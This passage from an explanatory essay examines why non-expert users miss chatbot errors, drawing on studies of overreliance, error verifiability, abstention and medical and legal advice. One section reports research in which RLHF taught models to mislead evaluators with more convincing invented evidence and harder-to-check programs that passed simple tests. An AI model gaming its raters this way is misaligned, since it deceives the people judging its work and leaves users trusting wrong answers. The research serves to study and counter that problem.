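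Official testing cannot fully replace the user's own judgement in subjects such as morality, where it takes expertise to recognise an expert, because people with different moral views will disagree about who should do the grading. Listening to everybody instead of choosing whom to trust doesn't seem to help either. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, which Nguyen describes, this led people towards the truth only if more confident speakers were assumed to be right more often. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. That assumption doesn't fit chatbots well, because how confidently they word an answer is a very poor guide to whether it is right.

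Nguyen's example of the friend with better judgement about race suggests a more modest approach, in which a user who knows part of a domain well questions a chatbot on that part before relying on it for the rest. This doesn't help a user who knows none of the domain. The Colombian results give the approach some support, because the better models were mostly better in all ten areas of law. But average accuracy was lower in some areas than others, at 81% in labour law and 71% in procedural law. A labour lawyer who tested a chatbot on labour law could probably pick out a good model, but would expect too much of it in procedural law.

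## Why plausible errors do most harm where the user knows least

A labour lawyer who relies on a chatbot for procedural law has two problems. The chatbot may make more mistakes there than in labour law, and the lawyer will notice fewer of them. The second problem would remain even if the chatbot were equally accurate in both fields. The argument that plausible errors do most harm where users know least has three premises:

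1. A model's wrong answers read about as well as its right ones.
2. Users catch wrong answers mainly with their own knowledge of the subject.
3. Outside the subjects they have learned, users have little of that knowledge.

If all three premises are true, more of what users accept outside their own subjects will be false. The third is close to a definition, so the argument depends on the other two. *Wrong with Confidence* supports the first, since it found that the wording of models' answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

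GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, provides some evidence for the second. Artificial Analysis reports that people with PhDs in the subject get 65% right, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The people who built the set picked questions that non-experts tended to get wrong, which exaggerates the gap. Still, on questions like these, a search engine doesn't make up for a lack of training.

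### Two users and one model

Suppose an expert and a novice ask a model the same 100 questions, and it gets 10 wrong for each of them. The expert catches 80% of the errors and the novice catches 10%. Neither rejects a right answer.

| Out of 100 answers | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 9 |
| Wrong answers caught | 8 | 1 |
| False share of accepted answers | 2.2% | 9.1% |

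The answers that the novice accepts are false about four times as often as the expert's. For any error rate e and catch rate c, the false share is

e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

The two users will also form different opinions of the model. The expert has noticed eight errors and the novice only one, so the novice will think the model more reliable despite being the worse judge. If each estimates the model's error rate from the errors they noticed, the expert will get 8%, which is close to the truth, and the novice 1%. Each error the novice misses leaves them with a false belief and also raises their opinion of the model.

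The novice could correct for this by dividing the number of errors they noticed by their catch rate (1 ÷ 0.1 = 10), but they would have to know that rate. The expert would also see one error in 100 answers from a model that was wrong only 1.25% of the time. And the novice has a 37% chance of noticing no errors in 100 answers. Only experiments can show how people's trust develops, but a novice could come to trust the model far too much without being careless.

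The table makes the novice look better than real users, who also reject some right answers. Suppose the novice rejects 20% of the right answers because they sound odd. The novice then accepts 72 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 11% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 10% if the novice had accepted everything. Judging answers reduces that percentage only if the user rejects wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

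The harm a false answer does depends on what the user does next. A pharmacist who accepts a wrong answer about a supplement may catch it later, when the dose on a prescription looks strange. A patient who accepts the same answer probably won't, because recognizing a strange dose takes the same knowledge as recognizing the wrong answer.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described a related lapse in a talk about media speculation. A newspaper reader sees that a journalist has misunderstood a subject the reader knows well, sometimes so badly that the article reverses cause and effect. The reader then turns the page and trusts the foreign news. Crichton called this the Murray Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after a physicist with whom he had once discussed it.

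Crichton's reader forgets evidence that the novice in the table never had, so a better memory would not help the novice. But most people are experts in something, and they can use that expertise to estimate how often a model is wrong in other subjects. A nurse might find eight errors in 100 answers about nursing and one in 100 answers about tax. This doesn't show that the model is better at tax, because she is much better at spotting errors about nursing. Eight in 100 is the safer guess for both subjects, but only a first guess, since a model's accuracy does vary between subjects.

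### Training on what raters can see

Developers can make errors harder to catch without meaning to. Many train their models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second gives its outputs high scores. A rater who misses an error gives the wrong answer the same rating as a right one. So this training discourages the errors that raters notice, does nothing about those they miss, and may reward changes that make errors harder to notice. It can therefore lower the users' catch rate in the table, whether or not it also lowers the model's error rate.

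Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on models with about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Another model wrote computer programs. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from before or after RLHF.

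After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although hardly any more of it was correct. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of those wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. With a different source of ratings, the figures were 47% and 70%. For programs, they accepted 30% of the wrong ones before training and 48% afterwards. If one program in ten were wrong, that change would raise the share of accepted programs that are wrong from about 3% to about 5%. The evaluators were competent and had tools and some time, so the 80% catch rate in the table looks too high.

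The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students evaluating them had to rely on their own three to five tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed the student's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58% and its faults were easier to find.

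Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people far less often. The trouble therefore came from rewarding what raters could see, and training in general was not to blame. (For programs, no people did the rating during training. The reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.)

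Developers now train chatbots on many math and programming tasks by rewarding correct answers, so plausible errors may be less of a problem on those tasks than they were in 2024. But most advice about supplements can't be tested automatically, so the reward has to depend on someone's opinion of the answer.

### Error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this problem called *error verifiability*, which is how well a model's justifications help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater, either a person or another language model, judges each answer first without the justification and then with it. The answers are divided into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first judgment was correct. Each group's score is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly with the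 justification, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the four.

The averaging prevents a rater from scoring well by agreeing with everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a rater is right 90% of the time too. On the balanced measure, that rater scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the chance level.

The table shows the four groups with the scores of Tulu 3.1, a small open model, on school maths problems. The last two columns show scores before and after *preference training*, in which a developer takes pairs of responses and adjusts the model towards the preferred one in each.

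| The answer is | Rater's first verdict | A good justification would | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Expose the error | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Reject | Leave the rater unconvinced | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Right | Reject | Win the rater over | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Right | Accept | Keep the rater's agreement | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Average | | | 0.85 | 0.82 |

After Tulu's preference training, raters judged its right answers slightly more accurately and its wrong answers less accurately. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the responses more fluent, which removed cues that had helped raters spot wrong answers.

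Their other results are more mixed. They tested Tulu and a second small model, OLMo 2, on four sets of questions, using three language models as raters. After preference training, the overall score fell only on the school maths problems. It rose a little for both models on harder maths and on two sets of academic questions. The scores were mixed because the raters' judgments changed in both good and bad ways. In all eight comparisons, raters became less likely to stick with a correct rejection, and in six they became less likely to catch an error they had first accepted. But in all eight they also became more likely to accept a right answer they had first rejected. Preference training seems to have made justifications more persuasive whether or not the answer was right, which helps users who are too suspicious but harms those who are too trusting.

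More accurate models generally had lower verifiability scores. On the school maths problems, Llama 3.1 was right 78% of the time and had an overall score of 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. When raters had at first accepted a wrong answer, Llama's justification led them to catch the error 60% of the time, and DeepSeek's only 7%. The one clear exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% of the harder maths problems right and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models on them, 0.83.

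The scores of the most accurate models are based on few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the harder maths problems right, leaving about three errors per 200 questions. Those errors may also come from the hardest questions, where the small models used as raters would have struggled whatever the justification was like. The same doubt applies to the results on preference training, because Tulu's accuracy on the school problems rose from 66% to 82% at that stage. Zhu and colleagues would need to compare the same justifications across models to settle this. Whether the cause is the justification or the difficulty of the question, a user will miss most of the errors that a better model still makes.

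#### The students

To check whether language models were a fair substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues recruited 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths screening test. Each judged eight bare answers and eight with justifications, drawn from a pool of 40, without scratch paper, a calculator or a search engine. They judged 84% of the bare answers correctly and 81% of those with justifications. With so few students, the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the justifications helped.

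The language models gained much more. When they had to judge a bare answer without working through it, they were right 55% of the time, and adding the justification raised that to 85%. So a justification can help a rater who has no view of the problem yet. This gives some reason to think explanations may help novices, at least in maths, where a reader can follow the written steps. The students could already do the maths, so we can learn little from their results about people who can't. The students' verdicts also agreed only moderately with the language models' (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), although Zhu and colleagues call the agreement high.

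#### What helped

Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications while keeping the final answers the same. Breaking the justifications into numbered steps, making them more formal or simplifying them did not reliably help, and all three made things worse on the school maths problems. Rewriting the least confident responses to sound unsure did not reliably help either. Hedging every response usually worked about as well, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

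Two methods did help:

- **Reflect-and-rephrase**, for maths. A model compares the response with other attempts at the same question, looks for places where they disagree, and rewrites the justification so that the doubtful steps stand out. This raised the overall score by 0.02 to 0.08 for each of the three small models they tried, but did not work reliably on factual questions.
- **Oracle-rephrase**, for factual questions. A stronger model checks each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version has a visible note beside any claim that is wrong or that the stronger model could not verify. This raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

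Both methods add information that the original justification lacked. Rewriting four paragraphs about a supplement as twelve numbered steps won't help a reader who can't judge them, but anybody can use a note that the dose is wrong. Somebody has to supply that note, though. If a stronger model does, the user is relying on that model, which may make the same errors as the first.

### When models abstain

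Everything so far assumes that a model answers every question. If it responds with "I don't know" instead of a made-up answer, the user gets a warning they can understand without expertise. Models now differ enormously in how often they give this warning.

Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer, using 3,000 questions on subjects that include law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In the autumn of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was at 11% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%.

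None of these figures is the share of a model's answers that are false, but for some models that share can be worked out. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the net score n and the guessing rate r written as fractions, the share of questions that the model got right is

(n + r) / (1 + r)

Carbon got about 59 of every 100 questions right and 5 wrong, and gave no full answer to the other 36, for a net score of 54. Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, for a net score of 48. If a user believed every answer, about 7% of the answers they accepted from Carbon would be false, compared with 21% from Opus. An expert who could catch most of the wrong answers might still prefer Opus for its six extra right ones, but a novice who couldn't catch them has good reason to prefer Carbon.

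These are difficult factual questions, so error rates on ordinary questions should be much lower. The rates have also changed quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in late 2025 that the top-ranked model guessed on 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this rate had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from its test in October, so figures from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

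The first premise is therefore weaker than it was a year ago, at least for some models. Zhu and colleagues' small models could not identify which of their answers needed a warning, but the Gemini 4 models evidently can identify many of the facts they lack. The premise still applies to the answers that a model does give. About one in fourteen of Carbon's answers on this test was false, and a novice could not easily tell which.

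### Questions that are hard only for the user

A question can be far beyond a user and still be easy for a model. A patient may not know whether aspirin is safe with a blood thinner, but the answer is in pharmacology textbooks and on thousands of web pages, so a current model is very unlikely to get it wrong. The user's ignorance makes errors harder to catch without making them more frequent.

So it matters a good deal whether 10% is a realistic error rate. OpenAI's own figures give a rough idea. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company went back to its original hallucination rates of 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that OpenAI had published almost nothing about the test, not even the number of questions. The rate could well be lower on everyday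 questions.

If the model is wrong only 1% of the time, ten of every 1,000 answers are false. The expert accepts two of them and the novice nine, so 0.2% of the answers the expert accepts are false, compared with 0.9% for the novice. The novice's rate is still about four and a half times the expert's, but the gap has shrunk from seven percentage points to less than one. Even a novice who caught no errors would accept only 1% false answers, less than half the expert's rate with the worse model, so a novice would gain more by switching to the better model than by becoming an expert and staying with the old one.

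This is the best reply to the argument, and it is probably good enough for most questions people ask. A 1% chance of a wrong answer about a boiler noise is no cause for worry, but the same chance of a dangerous error about a blood thinner might be, especially for someone who asks such questions every week.

The error rate on some questions can also be much higher than the 1% average. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions are routine and produce two errors, while the other 50 are unusual and produce eight. The model is then wrong on 0.2% of the routine questions and 16% of the unusual ones. A pharmacist would recognise an unusual question, such as one about a patient with a third medicine and poor kidneys, and would take more care over it. The patient has no reason to think their question is unusual, so they may rely on the 1% figure when the rate for their question is 16%.

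The novice also cannot easily tell which kind of model they have. Suppose a user asks 50 questions and notices no mistakes. For an expert, this is about 43 times as likely with the model that is wrong 1% of the time as with the one that is wrong 10% of the time, so 50 questions are nearly enough to tell the two apart. For a novice, it is only about 1.6 times as likely.

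## What experiments show about people judging answers beyond their knowledge

The last section used an illustrative figure for the novice, who caught one wrong answer in ten. Several experiments come close to measuring the real rate. They look for *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong AI answers, and *underreliance*, which means rejecting right ones. A study needs to measure both, because a person who rejects every answer will never accept a wrong one but will also reject all the right ones.

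### Telling good answers from bad ones

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The researchers combined these verdicts and classed 56% of the AI answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. *NEJM AI* later published the study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*.

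In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten questions and one answer to each, without knowing who had written it. The answers came from a pool containing 30 written by doctors, 30 accurate ones written by the AI and 30 less accurate ones written by the AI.

| Source of the answer | Share that participants called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Willingness to follow it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
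| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance, and so could all the differences between the doctors' answers and the less accurate AI answers.

These participants rejected 5% of the accurate AI answers and 13% of the less accurate ones, which is close to the novice's 10%. In the AI's original mix of answers, 44% were less accurate. If the participants had thrown out every answer they thought invalid from that mix, the share would have fallen only to 42%.

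In one question, a person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to doubt GPT-3's answer, and the caution may even make it sound more responsible.

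The study probably understates how well the public judged the answers. An answer could land in the low group with three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes", so some answers in that group may not have been wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their grades. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference. Three of the original four, who did know, rated the AI's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness.

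The doctors' answers were also a weak standard of comparison. HealthTap's doctors write quickly, and one reply about taping fingers is full of typos. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's, which may partly explain why they preferred the AI's.

Another 98 people tried to guess whether a doctor or the AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. Failing to recognise the author is much less serious than failing to recognise bad advice, but these people also couldn't tell when they were guessing, and rated their confidence at about 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

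People seem similarly receptive to AI advice about law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) compared people's reactions to legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers, in three experiments with 288 participants in total (Robbie, 2025, *People prefer AI for legal advice over lawyers, study finds*). In an article carried by Stuff, the researchers explain that people who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', and that people who did know were equally willing to follow either. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart only a little better than by guessing.

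The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's advice appealed to people partly because its language was more complex, while the lawyers used simpler words and wrote more. In the medical study, participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors'. A general preference for simple or complex answers therefore probably doesn't explain both results. The legal results also don't show that anyone made a mistake. Following ChatGPT is overreliance only when its advice is wrong, and choosing it is reasonable when its advice is better than the lawyer's.

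### When people have to ask the questions

The participants in these studies judged answers to questions somebody else had asked. In practice, users also have to decide what to tell the chatbot. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included this step in a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Each participant played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They chose a course of action on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally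 use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as people without a chatbot, but were worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot. (If a third of one group succeeds, odds 1.76 times as high mean that about 47% of the other group does.)

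Part of the problem was missing information. During the conversations, the models' replies included a relevant condition only 66–73% of the time, well below their score when given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more information later. The patient who doesn't think to mention a third medicine would have the same problem.

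The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice, to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. Neither could see the other's answer, and either answer might seem sensible to someone who thinks they have a bad headache.

Even when a model suggested the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.3 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' judgement added less than five percentage points.

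This is the most useful of the medical results for the patient with the supplement, because it covers the whole process and includes a comparison with ordinary life. But the models date from 2024, and newer ones may produce better follow-up questions, which would reduce the problem of missing information but not make users better at choosing between suggestions. The participants also had to imagine their illnesses, whereas a person with a real headache knows how much it hurts and has more reason to keep asking.

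Developers can't easily avoid such trials by having a language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients got better results than the real people. The simulated patients' scores were also only weakly related to how people did with the same model and scenario.

### What makes people check

A user who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it without checking, or may have checked and missed the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue in their review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that most studies cannot tell these cases apart. All 18 studies in their summary table looked at whether people relied on the AI, but only six looked at checking and two at doubt.

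In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions while a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its own answer to each. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

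Most people checked ordinary websites for either all six questions (82 people) or none (63 people). People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to look elsewhere. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it."

There was no detectable difference in how often participants opened another website when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. If they had been able to sense errors, they would have checked the wrong answers more often. Many said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, but the wrong answers in this experiment were the most common misleading ones in search results, so they usually sounded plausible.

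The questions were unusually tricky. One asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Another asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Yazan and colleagues counted 2009 as correct and 2000 as wrong, but acknowledged in an appendix that 2000 is right if a less formal declaration counts, so some participants may have lost a point for a defensible answer.

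The researchers first planned to use questions that chatbots got wrong on their own, but they dropped the plan because current models could answer most of them. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to errors that researchers chose. The errors that models still make on their own could be easier or harder to notice.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked more closely at what people do with an answer once they have it. They logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people from two universities, who worked with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions to make particular mistakes. Participants had 15 minutes for each task:

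- **A survival quiz.** They ranked items by their usefulness on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking, for example by arguing that matches were crucial on the moon because oxygen was limited.
- **A summary.** They summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, using a chatbot that slipped in up to eleven errors.
- **A travel plan.** They planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that had twenty false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

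On the trip task, people who kept more of the errors tended to paste long passages unchanged, five or six times a minute. People who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. On both the summary and trip tasks, people who kept fewer errors also tended to read the task first. One said they already had an idea of what they wanted to write before opening the chatbot.

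These are correlations, so they don't show that reading first would have helped the others. Participants had only fifteen minutes and were told to use the chatbot, and the researchers inferred what they were thinking mostly from their mouse and keyboard activity. The study is also limited as evidence about answers people can't check. Anyone could have caught the planted errors by comparing the summary with the article on the screen, so missing them was closer to automation bias.

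### How doubts disappear

Doubting a chatbot's answer may not be enough to catch its errors. In a study by Liu and colleagues, nine participants paused over a survival quiz, went back to the chatbot and typed a follow-up question, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" Users who did this tended to keep more of the chatbot's errors. One person reported telling the chatbot why they disagreed with it, and added that "it convinced me."

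Someone who asked the chatbot about the air already knew why matches are useless on the moon. That gave them an independent reason to reject its answer, but they let the chatbot judge that reason. A search engine would have settled the question, but the quiz did not allow outside sources. The chatbot had also been instructed to stand by its errors. Many real models change their answers more easily when challenged, but Huang and Zhang's tests showed that this doesn't prove the user is right.

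Blanchard and colleagues mention that people who use AI regularly may also let it monitor their thinking for them, which Shaw and Nave (2026) call "cognitive surrender". In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people did better on reasoning problems when an AI assistant gave the right answer and worse when it gave a wrong one. The same would be true of anyone who takes advice, so this result alone cannot show that people had stopped thinking. The participant who argued about the moon was still thinking, even though they lost the argument to a chatbot that was wrong.

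Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues report that the gap between people's confidence and a model's accuracy narrowed when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. Users can't make that adjustment themselves because the chat window doesn't show how confident the model is. But they can remember that extra paragraphs about a supplement, for example, are no reason to trust the answer more.

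A friendly tone may matter too. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a neutral chatbot and half a warm one, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but their estimate for right answers was almost as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree more in general, which hurts only when the chatbot is wrong. This is uncertain, though, because people with the warm chatbot did not choose significantly fewer correct answers.

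Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it. Four of them said its cheerfulness made them trust it less. The participants who didn't mention tone may have been influenced without noticing, or the tone may have had little effect on them.

General warnings do not seem to help much. According to Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes were about as likely to follow its diagnostic advice as those who did not. In another study, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more useful, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. This makes sense, because the patient already knows that chatbots make mistakes, but would have a better idea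 of what to do next if told that this one often overlooks a third medicine.

Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as a hospital or an airline. Customers may reasonably expect these chatbots to know the organisation's own rules. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots, and none that settled whether a familiar logo makes people check less. None of the studies they reviewed compared high-risk and low-risk subjects, so we don't know whether people are more careful with an answer about medicine than with one about baggage.

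### Whether expertise protects people

The obvious test is to show experts and novices the same answers and count the errors each group accepts. Shekar and colleagues' study comes closest, because physicians and members of the public both judged GPT-3's answers. But it cannot show how many errors the physicians missed, because the physicians' own verdicts decided which answers counted as accurate. A fair test would need a separate standard, such as what happened to the patients or a reference that neither group had seen.

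Physicians in the study saw serious faults in many answers that the public accepted. When the answers were unlabelled, physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' about equally, while the public preferred the AI's accurate answers to the doctors'. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. Expertise may have helped physicians look past clear writing without removing a prejudice about who wrote it. But one group of physicians had six members and the other had three, so some of the difference between them may have come from the individuals.

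Wen and colleagues' experiment had such a standard but included no novices. Its programming students still accepted up to 48% of the wrong programs. In Shekar and colleagues' study, laypeople accepted 87% of the less accurate medical answers. Although the tasks differ too much to compare directly, the results together suggest that competence helps a good deal but leaves many errors undetected.

Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with the topic of each question. People who said they were more familiar with it were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, and less likely to find the right answer. A little knowledge can make a wrong answer more plausible. For example, someone who has read a little about endangered animals may remember that elephants recognise themselves in mirrors, and so accept the chatbot's claim that they were the first animals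 other than primates to show this ability. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins.

People who said they knew more about AI and chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong, though they were no more likely to check its answers. Perhaps they were better at weighing what they found. But participants rated their own knowledge of AI, and the experiment did not test what they knew about subjects such as elephants or human rights law. It therefore gives users a reason to distrust their sense of familiarity, but provides little evidence about real expertise.

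Experts also make the opposite mistake of trusting AI answers too little. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and worse than the AI alone in both cases. In another, physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. These doctors could judge the answers better than any patient could, but they would have scored higher by relying less on their own judgment.

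### Rejecting right answers

Laypeople also underrely on AI. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. When people thought a question was too hard for it, they were much less likely to agree with its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. This helped them avoid some errors but also made them miss some correct answers, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. Thirty-one participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, while 19 said they trusted them. One explained that the chatbot's answers "were mostly wrong", although half of the answers it displayed were right.

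Such distrust does more harm when the AI is rarely wrong. Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, so a sceptic lost little. Suppose instead that a chatbot gets 50 answers in 1,000 wrong, and that its users, like the public in the medical study, reject 13% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. They would reject about 6 wrong answers and 48 right ones, so nearly nine in ten of the rejected answers would be correct.

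| Out of 1,000 answers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right (950) | 902 | 48 |
| Wrong (50) | 44 | 6 |

These users would accept most of the errors and still reject dozens of good answers. Telling them to be more sceptical might only make them reject more answers of both kinds, unless it also helped them tell the two apart. If rejecting an answer just means ringing a pharmacist, 48 unnecessary calls may be worth making to catch six errors about blood thinners. The harm is much greater if users ignore good advice and do nothing.

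It is hard to say how well those percentages would hold up outside an experiment. People who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one, while people who meet errors in three of six questions have good reason to become wary. The stakes are also different. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus ten pence a question, and Shekar and colleagues' participants only had to imagine being ill. Somebody about to swallow a capsule has a much better reason to check. A frightened patient might well ring a pharmacist but would still lack the knowledge to assess the answer alone, so real stakes probably improve people's checking more than their ability to judge an answer by reading it.

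## Checks a non-expert can make on an answer

Non-experts can check some answers because checking an answer can take much less knowledge than producing it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a supplement is unlikely to find an error by rereading the answer, however carefully, so they need a check that doesn't require knowledge of pharmacology.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Someone who has never solved a sudoku can find out for certain whether a chatbot has solved one correctly. A sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed in it. A hard one can take an hour to solve, but checking a finished one takes a few minutes and no skill. Each row, each column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and the printed digits must be unchanged.

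Checking a chatbot's sudoku solution includes comparing it with the printed digits, which is easy to forget. If the chatbot changed one of them, the grid can pass all 27 row, column and box tests and still be wrong, because it solves a different puzzle.

How easily a user can check an answer also depends on what the chatbot claims. A correct grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. But if the chatbot adds that there is only one solution, the user would have to rule out every other way of filling in the blanks to check that.

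A diagnosis is hard for a non-expert to check. Several illnesses can cause the same headache, so a diagnosis that fits every symptom may still be wrong, and ruling out the alternatives takes about as much knowledge as making the diagnosis. Legal strategy is hard to check even afterwards because, for example, a tenant who settles a dispute on a chatbot's advice never learns what a judge would have decided.

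Non-experts have the most trouble checking whether an answer leaves out something relevant. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) describes Claude giving plenty of useful information about a California campaign finance measure and summing it up as giving candidates more choice about funding. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was really about the influence of big money in politics. Other people may disagree with the reporter, but a voter new to the subject could confirm every sentence of Claude's summary without learning that the measure could be seen differently.

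### What makes a check useful

A useful check meets three conditions:

1. The user can carry it out with the time and means available.
2. It does not depend on the model that gave the answer.
3. It would probably fail if the answer were wrong.

Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not meet the second condition. Rereading the answer to see if it sounds right does not meet the third, because a plausible error also sounds right.

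The third condition makes a large difference. Suppose the patient is 90% confident in an answer and has a check that right answers pass 95% of the time. If wrong answers pass it only 10% of the time, a pass raises the patient's confidence to almost 99%. If wrong answers pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises it only to about 91%. An answer that fails the better check still has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the patient should look further before rejecting it.

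### Machine-checked proof

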